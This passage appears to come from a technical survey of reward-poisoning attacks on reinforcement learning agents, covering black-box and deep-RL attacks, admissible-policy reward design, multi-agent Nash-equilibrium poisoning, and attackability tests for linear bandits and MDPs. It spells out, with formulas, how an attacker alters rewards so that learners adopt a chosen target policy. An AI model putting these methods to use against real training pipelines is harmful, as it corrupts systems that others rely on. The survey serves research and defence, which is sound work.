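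Because $k_0$ grows only like $\log L$, the exploration term tends to zero as the number of learners increases, but not as $T$ increases. Longer training may reduce $k_0$ by making the learners more accurate, but $k_0$ is always at least $8\log(1/p)$, which is about 24 for $p=0.05$. For a single learner, the theorem gives no useful bound, whereas the white-box attacker's average cost still tends to zero as $T$ increases.

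With many learners, the attacker can spread out the burden of exploration and give each learner only one set of false rewards throughout training. If the attacker switched from coin tosses to the real attack partway through a learner's training, that learner's usual guarantees would no longer apply, because they assume a fixed environment.

An attacker who has already watched other learners behave naturally may be able to skip exploration. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attack's cost then has only the second term, with $m$ replaced by an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair. This version works even against a single learner. However, the attacker needs data on bad actions too, and competent learners rarely take them.

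Their paper contains no experiments, and its claim that the black-box attack's cost is "not much worse" than the white-box attack's is based on comparing two upper bounds. The two-state example suggests that exploration is worthwhile only on a very large scale. With $m=1$, 1,000 learners, $p=0.05$ and $\sigma=1$, the stopping rule requires about 15 million observations of each of the four pairs, or about 60 million steps. Replacing rewards with coin tosses adds at least 0.5 per step to the attack cost on average, so exploration adds about 30 million in total. It then reduces the penalty per deviation to about 2, compared with the safe amount of 11. An attacker who could have used the safe amount would reduce the total cost by exploring only if the later learners deviated more than three million times in total.

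### Neural-network learners

These attacks rely on tables, but deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to handle environments with far too many states for a table, such as one with a robot whose joints can be at any angle. In 2022, Xu and colleagues argued that the earlier optimisation problems become too complicated to solve in such environments and that no one could guarantee the quality of an approximate solution. Researchers therefore stopped looking for the smallest attack and tested whether attacks within a given budget would work.

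*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) attacks policy-gradient agents, which directly adjust a policy after each batch of experience. The attacker sees the whole batch before the agent learns from it and may alter the states, actions or rewards. It can alter only a limited number of batches, and the size of the change to each is also limited. The attacker keeps its own copy of the agent's network and uses it to predict the next policy with and without the attack. It then alters the batches where the attack would change the policy most.

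In Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows nothing about the environment in advance but knows which learning algorithm the agent uses, even in the version called black-box. They tested the attack on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with a target policy of always going right. Relatively small changes to any one of states, actions or rewards led agents to choose this action. Sun and colleagues gave no bound on how much an attacker must change to force a target policy, and their method plans only one update ahead.

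Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to know the algorithm. Their attacker doesn't learn anything about the environment either. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the attacker subtracts

$$\Delta\cdot d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the target's action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the actions are discrete, $d$ is 1 for every wrong action, so this is the blunt attack described above, with a penalty chosen by trial. Xu and Singh call it an "adaptive target attack", but the false rewards don't depend on what the agent has learned, so it isn't adaptive in the sense used by Zhang and colleagues.

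The largest single change is $\Delta$. To bound the total change, Xu and Singh assume that the agent's actions will be within an average distance $\eta$ of the best ones under the false rewards, except with probability $q$. If the target is the best policy under those rewards, the expected total is at most

$$(\eta+q)\,T\Delta.$$

This guarantee is conditional. No theorem shows that a given neural-network learner satisfies the assumption, and an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't check in advance that $\Delta$ is large enough. The bound also grows in proportion to $T$ unless $\eta$ and $q$ shrink during training.

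The experiments covered several standard control tasks and learning algorithms. The target policies were random or performed at a medium or expert level on the original task. The table gives four of the results, with the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's over all of training.

| Task | Target policy | Largest change allowed | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
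|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper | Random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack worked very well on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the agent remained much further from the target policy, and the attacker had to keep making large changes to the rewards. If the penalty was too small, the agent behaved almost as if there had been no attack. A larger penalty brought the agent's actions closer to the target but didn't always reduce the total change to the rewards, because each remaining deviation was penalized more.

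Xu and Singh also stopped the attack once the total change reached a fixed limit. The agent usually stayed close to the target for a long time afterwards, because it seldom tried other actions and so seldom saw their true rewards. A rival attack that also rewarded the target's actions reached the limit early, and the agent soon moved away from the target. In small MDPs, Rakhsha and colleagues had found the same disadvantage of rewarding the target's actions.

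On another simulated robot, Xu and Singh's attack was about as effective as that of Sun and colleagues and ran about 50 times faster. The comparison used only target policies that take the same action in every state, and Xu and Singh had to adapt their attack to the other method's budgets.

### Designing the attack during training

In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) returned to small MDPs and tried to find a minimal attack on an agent that is still learning. Their attacker can change each reward and sometimes report a false next state. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it must know which next states are possible so that it never reports an impossible one.

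The attack builds on the program of Ma and colleagues, with a margin in Q-values. The attacker minimizes the sum of the squared reward changes over all state-action pairs, plus a weighted sum of the squared probabilities of interfering with the next state. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't solve this program directly. It starts with a guess and improves it after each batch of the agent's experience by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps in directions estimated from samples. A growing penalty for violating the margin pushes the solution towards one that forces the target policy.

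The only test of the method was a small maze with a Q-learning agent, repeated five times. The agent learned the attacker's route, and its final Q-values had the required margin of 1. But the experiment supplied a transition for every state-action pair in every round, so the attacker never had to make the agent explore, which was the main difficulty for Rakhsha and colleagues.

Li and colleagues did not prove that the method converges, nor did they bound the total amount it changes rewards over time. Their objective counts each state-action pair once, however often the agent visits it. Their solution raises the reward for one of the target policy's own actions, so an online attacker has to change the reward every time the agent takes that action.

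Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later proved a sublinear cost bound for a black-box attack on a single learner. The bound applies to only one family of learners and requires strong conditions on the environment and the attacker's data.

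## Choosing among several acceptable target policies, 2020 to 2026

So far, the attacker has prescribed one action in every state, but many attackers would accept any of several policies. In the two-state example, an attacker who only wants the agent to leave A can let it keep choosing to stay in B, which lowers the $\ell_2$ cost from 2 to 0.82.

An attacker who accepts several target policies can compute the smallest reward change that forces each one and use the smallest of these, so accepting more policies never requires a larger change. This is difficult when there are many policies. If 20 states each have two acceptable actions, there are about a million acceptable policies, each with its own convex program.

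### Partial targets

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker specify a set of acceptable actions for each state. If the set contains every action, the attacker has no preference in that state. The attack succeeds when, in every other state, some acceptable action has a higher Q-value than all the unacceptable ones.

Accepting more actions makes an attack feasible under a lower cap on each reward change. The thresholds $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are proportional to the target's largest shortfall, where the shortfall in a state is now the Q-value gap between the best action and the best acceptable one. Suppose the attacker cares about only one state, whose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 2. The shortfall is 8 if only the third action is acceptable but 1 if the second is too, so accepting both lowers both thresholds by a factor of eight.

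The acceptable Q-tables form a convex set if, in each state, the attacker either wants one particular action or accepts any action. Otherwise, they may form a union of convex sets that is not convex. For example, a state may have three actions (wait, left and right), of which the attacker accepts any but waiting. Q-values of 2, 3 and 0 are acceptable because left is best, and 2, 0 and 3 are acceptable because right is best. Their average is 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which makes waiting best. A search that improves its solution step by step can therefore get stuck among tables where left is best when the minimal attack makes right best.

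Even when the acceptable Q-tables form a convex set, the rewards that produce them may not. The two-state example shows this, though the calculation isn't in the paper. Suppose again that the attacker only wants the agent to leave A. Raising the reward for staying in B from 1 to 1.2 is enough, and so is raising the reward for leaving B from 0 to 2.2. Averaging these two reward tables gives a reward of 1.1 for either action in B, and the agent then stays in A because staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9.9. Ma and colleagues could remove the maximum from the Bellman equation because their target named an action in every state. The maximum is needed again if the attacker has no preferred action in some state.

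### Admissible policies

In 2022, Banihashem and colleagues studied a reward designer who wants to keep an agent away from certain actions, perhaps because they are unsafe. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only admissible actions in the states it visits, whatever it would do elsewhere.

The agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose score is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best. Let $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(r)$ be the set of these policies under the new rewards $r$, and let $\rho^\pi(\bar r)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ under the original rewards. The designer's problem is

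$$\min_r\ \max_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(r)}\ \Big(\|r-\bar r\|_2 - \lambda\,\rho^\pi(\bar r)\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{every policy in } \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(r) \text{ is admissible}.$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the designer values performance on the original task compared with small reward changes. The objective uses a maximum because the designer plans for the worst policy the agent might pick. When $\lambda = 0$, performance no longer counts and the problem becomes a minimal reward attack with a set of targets. A solution exists whenever at least one policy is admissible, since a large enough reward for following that policy will make the agent adopt it.

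### Why the problem is hard

Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximate solutions are hard to find. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest reward change is at most some number $\xi$ or more than

$$\xi\,\sqrt{(|S||A|)^{1-p}}.$$

Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum. For small $p$, the factor is close to $\sqrt{|S||A|}$, which is 100 for 10,000 state-action pairs. The result holds with $\lambda = 0$, so the trade-off with performance does not cause the difficulty. By contrast, the 2008 proof for value-based policy teaching relied on the value of each policy to the interested party.

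The new proof encodes a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. Given $3k$ elements and a list of three-element sets, the task is to choose $k$ sets that contain every element exactly once. The MDP has a state for each element and a state for each set:

1. The agent starts by moving at random to one of the element states or to an extra "trap" state.
2. In an element state, one action is inadmissible. Each admissible action leads to a set that contains the element. These actions fall slightly short of the required margin over the inadmissible one.
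3. Raising the reward in a set's state by 1 closes this gap for all three of its elements. The designer therefore wants to raise the rewards of enough sets to cover every element.
4. In the trap state, the inadmissible action leads to a set chosen at random, so every increase in a set's reward makes that action more attractive. The designer can afford a total increase of $k$, but not much more.

If an exact cover exists, the designer raises $k$ rewards by 1, at a cost of $\sqrt k$. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} cover six elements at a cost of $\sqrt 2$. If the only sets are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1}, covering all six elements takes three increases, which is too many for the trap, so the designer must change rewards elsewhere. The MDP has many copies of the element and trap states but only one of each set state. The designer must therefore repeat these other changes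 in every copy, which produces the large gap between the two costs.

### Approximate solutions

Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with one that is easier to analyse. The designer chooses a single admissible policy along with the rewards, and this policy must beat, by $\varepsilon$, every policy that acts differently in at least one state the chosen policy visits. This is stricter than necessary, because the chosen policy must also beat other admissible policies.

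Suppose the state with three actions is the whole MDP, with rewards of 10 for waiting and 9 for left or right, and that waiting is inadmissible. With a margin of 4, the designer can raise the reward for left by 2.5 and lower the reward for waiting by 2.5, a change of 3.54 in Euclidean norm. Right is then only 2.5 below left, but the agent may choose it without harm. Under the stricter requirement, left must also beat right by 4. The smallest change that achieves this raises left by 3, lowers waiting by 2 and lowers right by 1, with a norm of 3.74.

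In general, the stricter problem adds at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}$$

to the objective, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive occupancy that any deterministic policy has in any state. To prove this, Banihashem and colleagues take the best solution to the original problem and the agent's best policy under it, then lower the reward for every other action in the states that this policy visits by $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$. In the three-action example, the bound allows an extra 6.9, while the actual extra cost is 0.2.

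The stricter problem is still NP-hard, but it becomes easy when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In each state, the admissible action with the highest reward requires the smallest reward changes to teach and also gives the best performance. The designer raises that action's reward and lowers any alternative's reward that is above a threshold to that threshold, which is 8 in the example.

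When actions do affect transitions, the designer has to choose a policy first. Teaching a given policy is still manageable, even if it never visits some states. The agent's behavior in those states matters only because it could make leaving the policy's path more rewarding, so the designer can use an upper limit on the states' value, which keeps the program convex. In the two-state example, however, B lies on the path of an agent that leaves A, so a high value at B helps the attack and an upper limit would not work.

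Banihashem and colleagues bound the total of the reward change and $\lambda$ times the lost performance. If the best admissible policy scores $\Delta_\rho$ less than the best policy overall, this total lies between

$$\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_\rho \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(\lambda + \frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta_\rho + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mu_{\min} = 0.01$, the factors in front of $\Delta_\rho$ are 1.05 and 101, so the bounds only loosely constrain the actual cost. A second pair of bounds uses the largest Q-value shortfall in any state a policy visits, minimized over all admissible policies. The QGreedy algorithm finds the minimizing policy efficiently. It repeatedly removes the state with the worst unavoidable shortfall, along with every action that might lead there, until it would have to remove a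 starting state. It then returns the best policy it found.

Constrain&Optimize is a local search designed for practical use. It starts with the best admissible policy and estimates the cost of teaching it. It then bans the policy's action in one visited state, finds the best policy that remains, and keeps the ban if the objective improves. The search stops when no single ban helps. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but it may not be the best possible.

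The experiments tested these methods in three small grid worlds with $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table gives the objective value of the stricter problem for each method's policy, and lower is better.

| Environment | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff with unsafe edges | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Three goals, the richest off limits | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
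| Grass to be protected | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the second world, the best admissible policy leads to a goal worth 10, while the local search chooses a policy that leads to a goal worth 5 because getting the agent to go there takes much smaller changes to the rewards. QGreedy does badly near the cliff, where its policy moves back and forth between the start and the next state forever. The local search was at least as good as the other two methods in every case, but the results don't show how close it came to the optimum.

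### Policies that visit different states

For an online attacker, the choice between acceptable policies also affects whether a low-cost attack exists. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test for such an attack on a single target by solving a convex program that keeps the target's own rewards unchanged. They extend the test to a set of targets by listing the permitted actions in each state and looking for the permitted policy with the largest margin over all forbidden actions. The policies in the set must all visit the same states.

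Their counterexample shows what can go wrong when the acceptable policies visit different states. Suppose the attacker accepts policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and false rewards can teach $\pi^1$. No low-cost attack can teach $\pi^2$, because of a state $s'$ that $\pi^1$ never visits. Both policies' first actions are permitted, so the program doesn't require the first action of $\pi^1$ to have a higher value than that of $\pi^2$. If the false rewards make the first action of $\pi^2$ the better one, the agent takes it and may arrive in $s'$, where the attacker can't make it behave as intended. The attacker therefore has to test policies that visit different states one at a time, and there may be exponentially many.

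Visiting the same states may not be enough either, because the program leaves rewards unchanged only for the policy it selects. If the false rewards make another permitted action look better, the agent may settle on that action, and the attacker might then have to alter the reward for it in every episode.

### Targets for several agents

With several agents, the attacker chooses a target for each, and the best action for one agent may depend on what the others do. Wu and colleagues avoid this dependence in their offline attack by making every target action dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the other agents do. For a problem with a single time step, let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s average reward in the poisoned data, $a_i$ its action and $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others. The attacker minimises the $\ell_1$ size of the change subject to

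$$R_i(\pi_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) \ge R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota \quad\text{for every } i,\ a_{-i} \text{ and } a_i \ne \pi_i^\dagger,$$

where $\iota$ is the margin. With several time steps, Q-values replace the rewards. The attacker then needs to assume only that agents never choose a dominated action.

Attacking the agents separately can waste effort, as in the earlier example, and can also be too weak. Suppose two agents each have the following rewards, the data contain each combination once, and the attacker wants both agents to take the first action with a margin of 1.

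| | Partner takes first action | Partner takes second action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes first action | 2 | 0 |
| Agent takes second action | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who ignored the partner would compare average rewards of 1 and 0.5, and could reach the margin by raising the 2 to 3. But an agent that sees the joint actions would still prefer the second action whenever its partner takes it, so both agents might settle on it. The joint attack instead raises the 0 in the top row to 2. This changes each agent's rewards by 2 instead of 1, but it makes the first action best in both columns.

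Wu and colleagues call the increase needed in each column a dominance gap. Here each agent has gaps of 0 and 2, so the total is 4. In a single-step problem, the size of the smallest attack is at least this total multiplied by the smallest number of records for any combination, and at most the total multiplied by the largest number. The total includes a small correction for limits on the rewards. Learners that allow for uncertainty have wider gaps.

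With $n$ agents and $A$ actions each, each state has $nA^{n-1}$ gaps at each time step. With two actions each, two agents give 4 gaps and 20 agents give about 10 million. Wu and colleagues construct data sets in which every gap is as large as possible, so the cost also grows exponentially with the number of agents. But the data set must grow just as fast, because the attack needs records of every combination of actions. The cost per recorded reward therefore does not grow with $n$ in these examples.

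When rewards must stay between $-b$ and $b$, the attack is feasible if the margin of error on each reward is at most $(2b-\iota)/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the number of time steps. For $b = 1$, $\iota = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, this limit is about 0.17. With five states, two agents with two actions each, and 95% confidence, about 1,100 records of each combination of actions in each state and time step are enough to meet it.

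An attacker needs to satisfy fewer conditions if the target is only made a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its action alone. In general, the agents might find a different equilibrium. In the table above, for example, both agents taking the second action is also an equilibrium. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) therefore considers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a single-step game of this kind, a pair of non-random actions is the only equilibrium exactly when each player would strictly lose by switching alone. With 10 actions each, this requires 18 conditions, compared with 180 for dominance. The attack is still a linear program, and it no longer needs data on every combination of actions.

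These games also allow targets that randomise, which are impossible to force on a single agent. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to choose each action a third of the time. A randomised target can't be dominant, because against any fixed action by the opponent, some action in the mix does at least as well as the mix. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) prove that a designer who sets the rewards of a single-step game directly can make a pair of strategies the only equilibrium exactly when both use the same number of actions, provided the desired value of the game lies strictly within the reward limits. The uniqueness condition isn't convex, so they first solve a convex program without it. They then make a small random change to the resulting rewards, which makes the equilibrium unique with probability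 1 and keeps the total change close to the minimum.

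## When no low-cost attack exists: bounded rewards and linear features, 2019 to 2026

The proof by Ma and colleagues that every target is feasible in a tabular MDP assumes that the attacker can set each reward separately and to any value. Attackers often have less freedom. For example, the reward for a click can only be 0 or 1, and a learner in a large environment usually assumes that rewards follow a formula with a few shared parameters. Under such restrictions, some targets are impossible to force, and others require an attack cost that grows in proportion to training time.

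### A controller that can learn only some policies

The same 2019 paper contains a learner for which the tabular result fails. It is a linear-quadratic controller, a standard tool in engineering. Its state $s$ and action $a$ are vectors of numbers, and the next state is $As + Ba$ plus noise. Rewards are the negative of a quadratic loss:

$$L(s,a) = \tfrac12 s^\top Q s + q^\top s + a^\top R a + c.$$

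Here $Q$ and $R$ are matrices, not Q-values or reward tables. The learner estimates $A$ and $B$ from the recorded transitions, and $Q$, $R$, $q$ and $c$ from the recorded rewards. It fits only losses that are bowl-shaped or flat in the state and that always penalise larger actions.

The best policy for such a loss is linear, $a = Ks + k$, so the attacker can't force a policy that isn't linear. Many linear policies are impossible too, because $K$ must have the form

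$$K = -\gamma\,(R+\gamma B^\top X B)^{-1}B^\top X A,$$

where $X$ solves a matrix equation called the Riccati equation, which depends on $Q$, $R$, $A$ and $B$. A target is feasible only if some permitted loss produces it.

A one-dimensional example, which is not in the paper, shows the restriction. If the next state is $s + a$, the formula becomes $K = -\gamma X/(R+\gamma X)$ with $X \ge 0$ and $R > 0$, so $K$ lies between −1 and 0. The controller can learn to approach its goal quickly or slowly, but not to move away from it ($K = 0.5$) or overshoot it at every step ($K = -1.5$). No false rewards can change this, because the learner fits only losses that do not fall with distance from the goal. The attacker can still choose where the goal is, through $q$.

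In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, the attacker redirected a simulated vehicle. The original loss brought the vehicle to rest at the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to stop at (0, 1). To guarantee a feasible target policy, the attacker used the optimal policy for a loss centred on the new point. Finding the smallest change to the rewards that forces this policy is harder than in the tabular case, because the learner's reward estimate is the solution of a constrained optimisation problem rather than a simple average. Ma and colleagues therefore solve a stricter convex problem, whose solution may change the rewards more than necessary.

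After the attack, the learned policy matched the target to every printed digit. The changes to the rewards in 400 records had an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. That is a typical change of about 0.04 to rewards with a typical size of 5.6. The comparison with the original norm has the same weakness as it did for the mazes.

### Rewards that must stay in a range

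Bounding the rewards does not protect a batch learner or a planning agent. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can report 1 for the target policy's actions and 0 for all others. In any discounted MDP, the target action's Q-value then exceeds that of every other action by 1 in every state.

In the online setting, a low-cost attack normally doesn't change the rewards for the target policy's actions, so it can fail when rewards must stay within a fixed range. In the two-state example, staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the target policy is always to move. If the reward for moving stays at 0 and the attacker can't report less than 0 for staying, then at best both actions are worth 0 and tie. (This calculation is not from the papers.) The unbounded attack described earlier avoided the tie by reporting −1 for staying.

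*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which the attacker can't even achieve a tie. It also has two states and the actions stay and move, but each episode lasts two steps and rewards are not discounted. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving earns 1 in either. The target policy is always to stay.

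From the first state, the target policy earns $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. An agent that moves and then stays earns at least $0 + 0.6 = 0.6$, because the attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0, but the 0.6 is a reward for one of the target policy's own actions. The target policy therefore earns at least 0.1 less. This kind of failure occurs when a deviation takes the agent to a state from which the target policy earns much more.

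Rangi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can replace the agent's action before the environment carries it out. In this example, that power alone is not enough. If the attacker changes the agent's move to a stay, the agent receives 0.25, remains in the first state and receives 0.25 again, so moving appears as good as staying. If the attacker lets the move go ahead, moving looks better.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can force any target policy whose own rewards have positive averages. Whenever the agent deviates, the attacker carries out the target's action instead and reports a reward of 0. Deviating therefore takes the agent where the target's action would have taken it, but without the reward. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment. Against a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, the total interference also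 grows like $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. No attack can do better against every such learner, because at least one robust algorithm keeps its regret sublinear when the total interference grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

With unbounded rewards, changing rewards is enough. In episodes of $H$ steps, the attacker replaces the reward for a deviation at step $h$ by

$$\mu_{\text{low}}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - \varepsilon - (H-h)\,(\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}).$$

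The first term is a cautious estimate of what the target's action earns. The last term assumes the worst case for the remaining steps, in which the target earns the lowest average reward in the environment and the deviating agent earns the highest. In the counterexample, an attacker who knew the averages would report $0.25 - \varepsilon - 0.75 = -0.5-\varepsilon$ for moving at the first step. Moving and then staying would be worth $0.1-\varepsilon$, compared with 0.5 for the target.

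This attack refines the blunt penalty and works without knowledge of the MDP. The attacker estimates rewards but not transitions, so a single learner is enough, whereas the 2021 attack by Rakhsha and colleagues needed many. The cost bound is again of order $\sqrt T$. As in Liu and Shroff's bandit result, the weakness is that the false rewards drift during training.

### Actions that share features

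The impossibility result of Rangi and colleagues covers only attackers who never change the target policy's rewards. Research on linear models instead examines whether any low-cost attack could succeed, including one that sometimes changes those rewards.

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) began with linear bandits in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* Each arm in a linear bandit has a known list of features $x$ and an average reward of $x^\top\theta$, where all arms share the unknown parameter vector $\theta$. A reward from one arm therefore changes the learner's estimates for the others.

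In one example, a single state has three actions with features (0.8, −0.5), (0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.5). The middle features are the average of the outer two, so the middle action's reward is always the average of the outer rewards and can't be higher than both. The table uses made-up true rewards to show what an attacker can do with false rewards between 0 and 1 if the target's reward must stay the same.

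| Action | True reward | Best false rewards for the third action | Best false rewards for the middle action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.5) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The attacker can make the third action best by 0.1, although it is truly the worst. The middle action can only tie.

LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear bandits, would never choose the middle action. The middle action's estimated reward is the average of the outer actions' estimates. Its uncertainty bonus, however, is less than the average of theirs, because the bonus behaves like the length of a vector, and the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. The middle action's estimate plus bonus is therefore always below the average for the outer two, whatever rewards the learner has received.

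A learner that keeps a separate average for each action has no such protection. An attacker could report 0 for both outer actions, and the middle action would win with its true reward of 0.4. The definition of "attackable" requires a low-cost attack against every no-regret learner. If a target isn't attackable, at least one such learner resists low-cost attacks, but others may still be vulnerable to them.

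Wang and colleagues prove that a target arm in a linear bandit is attackable exactly when some parameter vector of length at most 1 leaves its reward unchanged and makes every other arm strictly worse. A convex program finds the largest possible gap between the target arm and the next-best arm. Ordinary bandits are the special case in which each arm has its own feature, and they conclude that these are always attackable. But their proof lowers the other arms' rewards as far as necessary, which may violate the limit on length. For example, if the target arm's average reward is −0.9 and there are two other arms, both of their rewards would have to be below −0.9. The squares of the three rewards would then add up to more than 2.43, but the limit is 1.

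### The test for linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended this test to MDPs with several steps. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features, with norm at most 1. The pair's reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, and its transition probabilities are also linear in $\phi(s,a)$, so Q-values are too. A tabular MDP is the case in which every pair has its own feature.

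The attacker looks for false parameters $\theta^\dagger_h$ that give the target the largest gap:

$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \varepsilon & \text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s),\\ \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\ \|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2 \le \sqrt d. \end{cases}$$

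The first two constraints apply at every step $h$ and in every state $s$ that the target policy visits at that step.

- The first makes the target's action better than every alternative by a Q-value margin of $\varepsilon$.
- The second keeps the true rewards for the target's actions, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent complies.
- The third keeps the false parameters within the size that the model allows for true ones.

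The program is convex for the same reason as in the batch problem. The theorem states that the target is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^* > 0$.

One direction gives an explicit attack. If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker replaces the reward with the one given by $\theta^\dagger$ whenever the agent deviates from the target policy, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. As in the tabular case, each deviation adds to the agent's regret, so a no-regret learner deviates rarely enough that the total attack cost grows sublinearly.

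For the opposite direction, one resistant learner is enough. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that a low-cost attack made it follow the target in nearly every episode:

1. Almost all the rewards it received along the target's path would be true, so its estimates there would approach the true values.
2. Each time it chose the target, it would have to rank the target's actions at least as high as the alternatives.
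3. Its estimates would then correspond to false parameters that satisfy the constraints with a gap of at least zero. If $\varepsilon^*$ is negative, no such parameters exist, so the attack can't succeed.

This argument still holds if the attacker occasionally changes the target's rewards, because with a sublinear budget those changes affect too small a share of the data to matter in the long run.

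With one-step episodes, the test is essentially the one for linear bandits, and a cap on each reward change can replace the third constraint. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also report that the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues has $\varepsilon^* = -0.1$. This value is correct if episodes can start in either state and false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The program as printed limits only the length of $\theta^\dagger$, which is at most 2 in this example. Under that limit alone, the attacker could report −1 for moving and the gap would be 0.9, so the reward range has to be an explicit constraint.

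### How far the theorem reaches

The printed program can also underestimate the value of deviating. It assumes that an agent returns to the target policy after one wrong action, but it doesn't require the target's actions to be best in states the target never visits. Suppose that the target's first action earns 0 and leads with equal probability to a state where the target earns 0.2 or one where it earns 1. The alternative leads to a state off the target's path, where some action has the same features as the one that earns 1. That action must also earn 1, so with rewards between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at least 1, compared with 0.6 for the target. Yet if the target policy specifies a different action in that state, the program can set the specified action's reward to 0 and find a positive gap. Using the highest value available in unvisited states would correct this and keep the program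 convex.

The proof for negative gaps uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB. The standard version has a fixed regularisation term of 1, which pulls the learner's weights slightly towards zero. The modified version uses $4HS\sqrt{dt}$ in episode $t$, where $S$ is the number of states. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps, this term outweighs all the data for the first 6.4 million episodes. The modified learner's regret is still sublinear, but the proven bound grows like $T^{3/4}$.

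The modification is meant to keep the learner's weights shorter than $1/(2S)$ to satisfy the third constraint. The proof also needs the learner's estimates to approach the target's true Q-values. Weights that short can't represent a Q-value above $1/(2S)$, which is 0.025 for 20 states, so both conditions can hold only if the true values are that small. The argument is therefore incomplete for targets that only the size limit rules out. It is stronger for targets like the middle action, which no rewards of any size can make strictly best.

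The theorem classifies a gap of exactly zero as robust, but the detailed proof covers only negative gaps. For $\varepsilon^* = 0$, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider only attacks that obey the program's constraints and therefore leave the target's rewards unchanged. An attack outside this class can succeed. The bounded two-state example has a gap of zero, because staying and moving can at best tie. Suppose the attacker reports 0 for staying and adds a bonus of $T^{-1/4}$ for each move, which is about 0.03 if training lasts a million episodes. A learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ will then stay on at most order $T^{3/4}$ steps, and the bonuses also total order $T^{3/4}$. The total cost is sublinear, so the attacker can force such learners to adopt the target even though $\varepsilon^* = 0$.

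The middle action also has a gap of zero, but a small bonus doesn't help there, because any linear change in rewards that raises the middle action's reward raises the average of the outer two by the same amount. A gap of zero therefore doesn't determine whether a low-cost attack exists.

### When the attacker has to estimate the parameters

The program requires the true rewards for the target's actions, which an attacker may not know. Wang and colleagues solve this problem for linear bandits with a two-stage attack. In the first stage, the attacker feeds the learner false rewards that make the target arm appear best, so the learner pulls that arm often and the attacker can record its true rewards. In the second stage, the attacker solves the program with the estimated reward and, if the gap is positive, changes only the rewards of the other arms.

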